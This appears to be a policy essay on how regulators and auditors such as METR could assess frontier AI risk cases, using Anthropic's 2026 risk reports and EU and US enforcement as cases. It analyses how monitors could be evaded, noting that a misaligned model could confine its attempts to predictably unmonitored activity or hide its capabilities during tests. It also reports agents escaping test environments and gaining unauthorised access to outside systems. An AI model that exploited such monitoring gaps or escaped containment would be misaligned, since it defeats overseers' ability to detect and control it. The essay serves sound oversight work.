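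The claim about covert capabilities matters most. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic itself says many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Without this claim, the absence of observed scheming would be weak evidence that there was none. The evidence for it comes from tests in which the models were bad at disguising their actions and at reasoning without writing out their steps. But a model that was good at hiding might also hide that ability in a test. An auditor with time to examine only one claim should choose this one and use tests that the models are less likely to recognise.

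The judgements about prevention rely more directly on learned components. According to Mowshowitz, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 monitor how staff use Anthropic's models, and Opus 4.8 also reviews code changes. The monitors belong to the same family as the models they monitor, so they may share weaknesses. A further stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the true alarms. People then read about 50 sessions a week.

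Anthropic argues in part that a misaligned model would need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, and that monitoring would catch at least one. The Opus 4.8 monitor reviews a quarter of the potentially harmful actions from the most common coding tools. If a model made ten separate attempts there, the chance that this monitor would review at least one is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. That is reassuring only if the attempts fall at random, and Anthropic concedes that some of its agents' activity goes unmonitored in ways that a sufficiently aware AI could predict. If a model confined its attempts to that activity, no monitor would review any of them, however many it made.

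### Why the rating rose to "low"

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. This change did not come from any step in the formula. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. In effect, it sensibly added a term for the chance that its argument was wrong, but it did not say how large the term was.

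Mowshowitz also spotted an inconsistency. The overall risk cannot be "very low" if the risk from engineered misalignment alone is "low", because the total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. Defining each term as a range of probabilities would have made this error easier to catch.

### What METR concluded in October and November

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on the August argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

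In safety-case terms, METR accepted an inability argument but was unconvinced by the trustworthiness and safeguard arguments. Its agreement on "low" is therefore less durable than it appears, because an inability argument can fail as soon as the developer trains a stronger model. It may also be hard to tell when that happens. Axios quotes Anthropic as saying that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

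METR had Anthropic's internal version of the report, and examples withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public version would therefore have given too much credit to an important step in the argument, the claim that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. METR kept its overall rating only because it had another reason for it.

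Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based only on the internal report. They had access to confidential text but ran no tests, so the review hardly reaches AAL-1. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

METR had much greater access for its next assessment, which covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress.

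Readers cannot check this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

METR handled redacted evidence well. Its agreement with Anthropic let it disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, similarly states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no other redacted information was important to its conclusions. A regulator could require such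 a statement in every audit and have a second expert interpret the redacted evidence.

### Audits that use AI

Auditors increasingly need AI to read the evidence, because a developer may hold hundreds of millions of transcripts. Anthropic's search for incidents where its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems shows why that AI also belongs on the dependency list.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that missed an incident. Anthropic used an AI agent to find test transcripts in which a model might have had internet access, scanned about 141,000 of them, and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while assembling files for METR, staff discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January.

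Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Stan (2026) points out in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* that all four came from tests built by the same outside partner.

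The AI that chose what to examine left out the files relevant to the fourth incident, so reading the 141,000 transcripts more carefully could not have uncovered it. An auditor should use a written rule to define which material is searched, and check that material against records that involve no AI. Network logs, for example, could list every test machine that contacted the internet, whatever the transcripts contained. Someone collecting files for a different purpose also helped uncover the incident, which is a reason to have outsiders request raw records even when the developer has already searched them.

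Finding the four known incidents again is encouraging but proves little about unknown ones. A search that caught only 47% of incidents would still find all four 5% of the time, so the result supports a catch rate above about 47% at 95% confidence. That estimate assumes the four cases were unrelated, but they shared a partner and a cause. Reading unflagged transcripts at random would not add much, because finding no incidents in 3,000 of roughly 472 million would still be consistent with more than 400,000 incidents. As with the test grader, planting known cases of many kinds would be a better check, provided some lacked the obvious signs the initial scan looked for.

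Claude was searching the transcripts of other Claude models, so it may share their blind spots. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could also summarise information too sensitive for auditors to see. If the developer supplies the summariser, the auditor has to trust the developer's model about the information the developer has most reason to hide.

Outside auditors should disclose their use of AI too. Cotra says METR described its methods in a report on an incident at OpenAI but did not publish its prompts. There may be good reasons to keep prompts from the public, but a regulator should be able to see them and rerun part of the analysis.

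### Independence

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, with company hardware and a place to work. A Japanese news report by Akinai (2026) adds that Anthropic has no veto over their published risk analysis. These terms are better than those of the August review.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written a month earlier, concludes that it is not. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw. Embedded evaluators are modelled on banking supervisors, who also work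 inside the firms they oversee but have legal powers.

The objection about authority is the most serious, because a company that can end an auditor's access can do so when the findings matter most. Only a law or an enforceable contract would prevent that. As for social ties, METR's published criticism suggests that they have not silenced it, though nobody can know what it would have written without them.

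Anthropic added an internal check on its risk reports in April 2026, when it changed its safety policy. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, can request outside reviews of the reports and must approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz notes that the trust had not requested a review of the August report when that report came out.

Auditors can also lose independence by helping a developer improve the argument they will review. The October 2025 pilot went through several rounds of revision with METR, and Anthropic substantially changed its threat models as a result. The argument presumably improved, but METR then had to judge a document it had helped to shape. A regulator could let one organisation advise the developer and require another to write the final review.

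### Funding and liability

When a developer chooses and pays its auditor, an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial relationships, standardising the terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a friendly auditor, and imposing a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry. They also want auditors to draw income from several sources at AAL-2 and above, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. A regulator could collect a fee from every frontier developer and assign the auditors itself, though it might have little choice because so few organisations are qualified. Licensing auditors would not remove the incentive to be lenient, because a licensed auditor can still depend on one client.

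Brundage and colleagues list clear liability rules among the conditions for a working audit system. The PIP case shows how unclear they can be. The European Court of Justice held in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act on signs that a device might not comply. Germany's highest civil court then rejected one patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland, but a Paris appeal court found the company negligent in 2021.

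An auditor that faces no liability risks only its reputation if it overlooks an obvious problem. One that is liable for every harm it failed to predict would refuse the work or write reports too vague to be wrong. A workable rule would make auditors liable for skipping checks that the agreed level of audit requires, but not for honest errors of judgement. At AAL-1, an auditor would not be liable for missing a secret training run, but could be liable for reporting a test it never ran. The developer should be liable for evidence it concealed from the auditor. A favourable audit should not shield it from claims by customers who lose data.

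## Granting, limiting and withdrawing permission

After an auditor reports on the evidence, the regulator has to decide what the developer may do. It has options besides approval and refusal.

| Decision | State of the evidence that justifies it |
|---|---|
| Accept | The total risk, including doubt about the evidence, is within the limit, and an outsider has checked the figures that matter most |
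| Accept within limits | The evidence is good for some uses, users, permissions or volumes, and the developer can enforce the boundary |
| Accept for a fixed time | The main doubt is one that experience in use can settle, and the harm in the meantime is tolerable |
| Require a safeguard that is not learned | The learned safeguards share a weakness, or most of the risk comes from doubt about their tests |
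| Refuse | No available limit or safeguard brings the risk down far enough, or the developer will not let anyone check |
| Reopen | Something the decision relied on has changed or turned out to be false |

### Deciding on the invented agent

The regulator cannot simply accept the agent. Its residual-risk table shows 69 permanent losses per million tasks, and the developer's own limit is 0.1.

The regulator could bring expected losses down to one a year with a volume limit alone, but it would have to cap all customers' combined use at about 14,500 tasks a year, or 0.15% of the planned ten million. Limits on use and permissions are more practical. The regulator could exclude hospital records, for example, and let the agent delete only from tables that the customer has listed.

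Because most of the 69 losses come from doubt about the tests, the regulator should require a safeguard that isn't learned, such as hourly backups that the agent cannot reach. If one restore in 1,000 failed, the 69 losses would fall to 0.069, which is just within the limit. The developer would need about 3,000 test restores without a failure to support that rate, which a script can run. The claim would also have to change, because restoring from an hourly backup can still lose up to an hour's work.

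If the tests were unrepresentative, customers could suffer about ten permanent losses a year even with the backups. The regulator can find out by granting permission for six months and 300,000 tasks, which would include about 300 destructive actions, as many as in the original test. In the worst case, the expected number of permanent losses over that period is 0.3. If the classifier again misses about 15 of the 300 actions, the original tests were probably representative and the regulator can allow more tasks, whereas 60 misses would mean the tests were unrepresentative.

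The permission should lapse after six months unless the developer reapplies with these results. Without an expiry date, the regulator would have to prove that the agent was dangerous to stop it.

If the developer also wanted the agent to manage the backups, the regulator should refuse, because the total could return to 69.

### European powers since August 2026

A frontier developer does not need the European Commission's approval to release a model in the European Union, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to intervene after release. *Article 93* of the AI Act lets it ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also make a developer's own commitments binding, which amounts to accepting the model within limits. Under *Article 101*, a developer that ignores a request under Article 93 risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide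 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. Officials may demand as much access to a model as the developer's own staff have, including access to its weights. They may also make the developer switch off any logging that would record their tests. A developer that saw the tests could train its next version to pass them. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

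The European Commission would rather start with technical dialogues with developers, which its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "a first tool of choice", than with these powers. Staffing may also limit their use, since the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

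Two incidents from the summer are the first test of the powers. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission has said only that it is assessing the replies.

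The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers incidents that happened during testing. The Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If that argument fails, the Commission's powers would not cover testing, even though frontier models have already harmed outsiders at that stage. A regulator that grants permission only at release would have the same gap in its powers.

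These powers, like the Code of Practice, apply to models, not to every product built on them. A database agent that runs on another company's model would instead come under the Act's high-risk rules, but only if its use counted as high-risk. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives December 2027 as the new starting date for certain high-risk systems that are not part of regulated products.

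### The American framework and the June withdrawal

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a "voluntary framework" for government review of frontier models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the order states it does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system by executive order without authority from Congress.

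On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

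The government then relaxed the controls in stages, first letting trusted American organisations use Mythos. It lifted most of the remaining restrictions after Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. The Commerce Secretary said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. Meanwhile, under pressure from the government, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to organisations that federal officials had vetted. OpenAI objected to such a process becoming a "long-term default", according to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026).

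Regulators have good reason to reconsider a permission when someone finds a new way around a safeguard, and restoring access in stages is sensible. But the government used a tool that sorts users by nationality, although the danger depended on what users asked the model to do. It also didn't publish a standard for other developers to meet. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "arbitrary" and suggests that the administration's earlier dispute with Anthropic may have been the real motive. Officials could address that suspicion by publishing the evidence and the test that Fable eventually passed.

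The framework is just as hard to judge. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finalised it in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still could not establish which models the framework covered.

### Who has to prove the risk

Congress could replace this arrangement with a law, but people disagree about how strict it should be. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would need no licence under the bill. The government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already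 before Congress. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* giving the government the power to block risky training.

Licensing would let the government remove an evaluator that passes unsafe models. But it could leave almost nobody qualified to do the work, so temporary licences for the existing groups would be a reasonable start.

The burden of proof matters more. Usually neither side can prove its case about a catastrophe that has never happened, so the side with the burden will tend to lose. In its October review of Anthropic's models, METR judged that the risk was low but that the company's case for this was inadequate. On those findings, the models would stay in use if the government had to show an imminent catastrophe, but Anthropic would probably have to withdraw them if it had to prove they were safe.

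The developer should have to justify every entry in the residual-risk table, since it holds the evidence, and the government should have to defend in public the limit it sets. For emergencies, Europe's prima facie standard is better than requiring proof of an imminent catastrophe, because a regulator may get such proof only once the harm has begun. A short time limit on emergency orders would protect developers from a government acting on a grudge.

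### Whether certification fits frontier models

Critics of certification argue that it was designed for products unlike frontier models. A runway detector has a bounded operational design domain, but a frontier model accepts any text, and some of its users deliberately attack it. There are no accident statistics for the worst risks, and a developer may release a new model before a regulator has finished assessing the last one.

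Regulators can partly solve the first problem by approving a particular use instead of the model. Testers can describe the domain of an agent that works on three named databases with fixed permissions. This helps when the harm depends on what the product can access, but not when it depends on the information the model can provide, because a model can give advice on building a weapon without access to any database. For that kind of harm, regulators can only restrict who uses the model, require safeguards, or refuse permission.

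Deliberate attacks are harder to cover in a certificate. Levy and Perl exclude them from their statistical method because they modelled it on aviation, which treats failures as random. A regulator should assume that someone will eventually get round any safeguard, and should examine how quickly the developer would find out and what the developer could do then. Anthropic could switch off Fable because it ran the model on servers it controlled. Nobody can recall a model whose weights are free to download, so its developer should need much stronger evidence before release.

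Like a frontier model, a new type of aircraft has no accident statistics, but engineers have measured how metal cracks and pumps wear out. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a frontier model might cause a catastrophe. Regulators can count warning signs, such as agents that leave their test environments, and can limit what a model may do. But critics are right that regulators cannot honestly certify that the chance of catastrophe is below one in a million.

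To keep pace with developers, regulators can use a change control plan for routine updates, but not for a new base model. Amodei proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, which would give assessors some time. Congress could also exempt a model regulator from some of the procedures that slow down other agencies, but that would weaken the protection against arbitrary decisions that the June withdrawal suggests developers need. Rigid technical standards would make it harder to keep pace. Feakins and colleagues object to proposals to turn safety case arguments into fixed rules, because a safety case has to change with the system. A regulator should set the limits on harm and let developers choose how to show that they meet them.

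Much of the three older regimes still applies despite these objections. Aviation's cap on harm still works, as does its rule that developers must verify the version in service, but its method of counting examples for each combination of conditions does not. Regulators can keep car regulation's duty to report weaknesses and, at least for accidents, its method of deriving an error rate from a tolerated level of harm. Its benchmark of a careful human driver has no equivalent for a model that does things no person can do. Regulators can also keep the change control plans and staged oversight used for medical devices, but they should not clear a model because it is similar to an older one, since the new model may have dangerous abilities that the older one lacked.

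### Approving what nobody can fully assure

Other critics think conditional approval is too generous. Customers may read "approved" as "safe" and never see the conditions. The developer can cite the approval in its advertising and in court, and the officials who granted it may be reluctant to admit a mistake. Feakins and colleagues describe a related danger, which safety engineers call "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision.

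People are much less likely to mistake a permission for a guarantee if regulators state its limits. For example, regulators can write "permitted until 30 June for customers with hourly backups" instead of "certified". They should also publish what the developer failed to show. Developers in Europe can release models without approval, so a conditional permission would be stricter than the present rules there.

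The objection is strongest when nobody could tell whether a condition had failed. For the invented agent, a failed restore or an unapproved deletion leaves a record that ordinary software can find. If the condition is that a model "has no hidden dangerous goals", a failure leaves no such record, and the first clear sign of it may be a catastrophe. A regulator should grant conditional permission only if someone can detect the failure of each condition in time to act. Otherwise, it should require a safeguard that works even if the condition is false, or refuse permission.

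### What delay costs

Refusing or delaying a system that outperforms people also does harm. Suppose a driverless fleet would drive a billion miles next year in place of people. At the American rate, human drivers would cause about 11 deaths over that distance. If the fleet halved the death rate, delaying it for a year would lead to five or six more deaths than approving it. If it doubled the rate, approving it would lead to about 11 more deaths than delaying it. On those figures, delay saves lives on average only if the chance that the fleet would double the rate exceeds one in three. Waymo's record suggests that a much safer fleet is possible. Starting with a tenth of the fleet would cut the extra deaths from a mistaken approval by nine-tenths.

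The same reasoning applies to the agent, because employees also delete the wrong table. If employees cause 100 permanent losses per million tasks, an agent that causes 69 is an improvement, even though it exceeds the developer's limit. The developer should therefore measure the employees' loss rate and include it in the application.

This argument works where the system replaces people at a known task and its failures are limited in scale. It is much weaker for catastrophic risks. Delaying a frontier model may postpone medical discoveries, but the regulator has no human failure rate to compare with the chance that the model helps to start a pandemic. It also cannot learn about that risk by first allowing the harm on a small scale.

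### What should reopen a decision

The European implementing regulation lists grounds on which the Commission can reopen a closed case, including ineffective measures, broken commitments, misleading information and a significant change in a model's systemic risk. A developer can't tell in advance exactly what would count as ineffective or significant, so regulators should write numerical triggers into each permission wherever they can.

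| Trigger | Threshold for the agent | Immediate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Incident rate | Two permanent losses in a year | The developer explains both within a week |
| Incident rate | Three permanent losses in a year | The agent loses the right to delete |
| Warning sign | The classifier fails to flag more than 8% of destructive actions in a month | A person reviews every deletion before it runs |
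| New version | A new base model, or any change outside the approved plan | The permission does not cover the new version |
| Failed assumption | An action bypasses the gateway, or the agent gains access to the backups | The agent loses the right to delete that day |
| Change of use | A customer connects patient records or an unlisted type of database | The agent may only read that customer's data until the regulator decides |

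The thresholds for losses allow for bad luck. If the true rate were the tolerated one loss a year, two or more losses would still occur in 26% of years, but three or more in only 8%. For a catastrophic harm, the regulator cannot wait for a first incident, so all the triggers must be warning signs or failed assumptions.

The developer may not notice a change of use, because customers make it. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) partly addresses this. When another company turns an AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell it about "known limitations and failure modes". But the provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may make that change. A regulator should not accept such a ban in the terms of service as a safeguard, and should require the developer to check what customers connect to the agent.

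The effects in the table should be automatic, because a small regulator cannot investigate every case before acting. They should also be partial where possible. When Anthropic disabled its two models in June, every customer lost them at once. If the invented agent instead loses only its permission to delete records, customers can keep using it to search and update them while the developer finds the fault.
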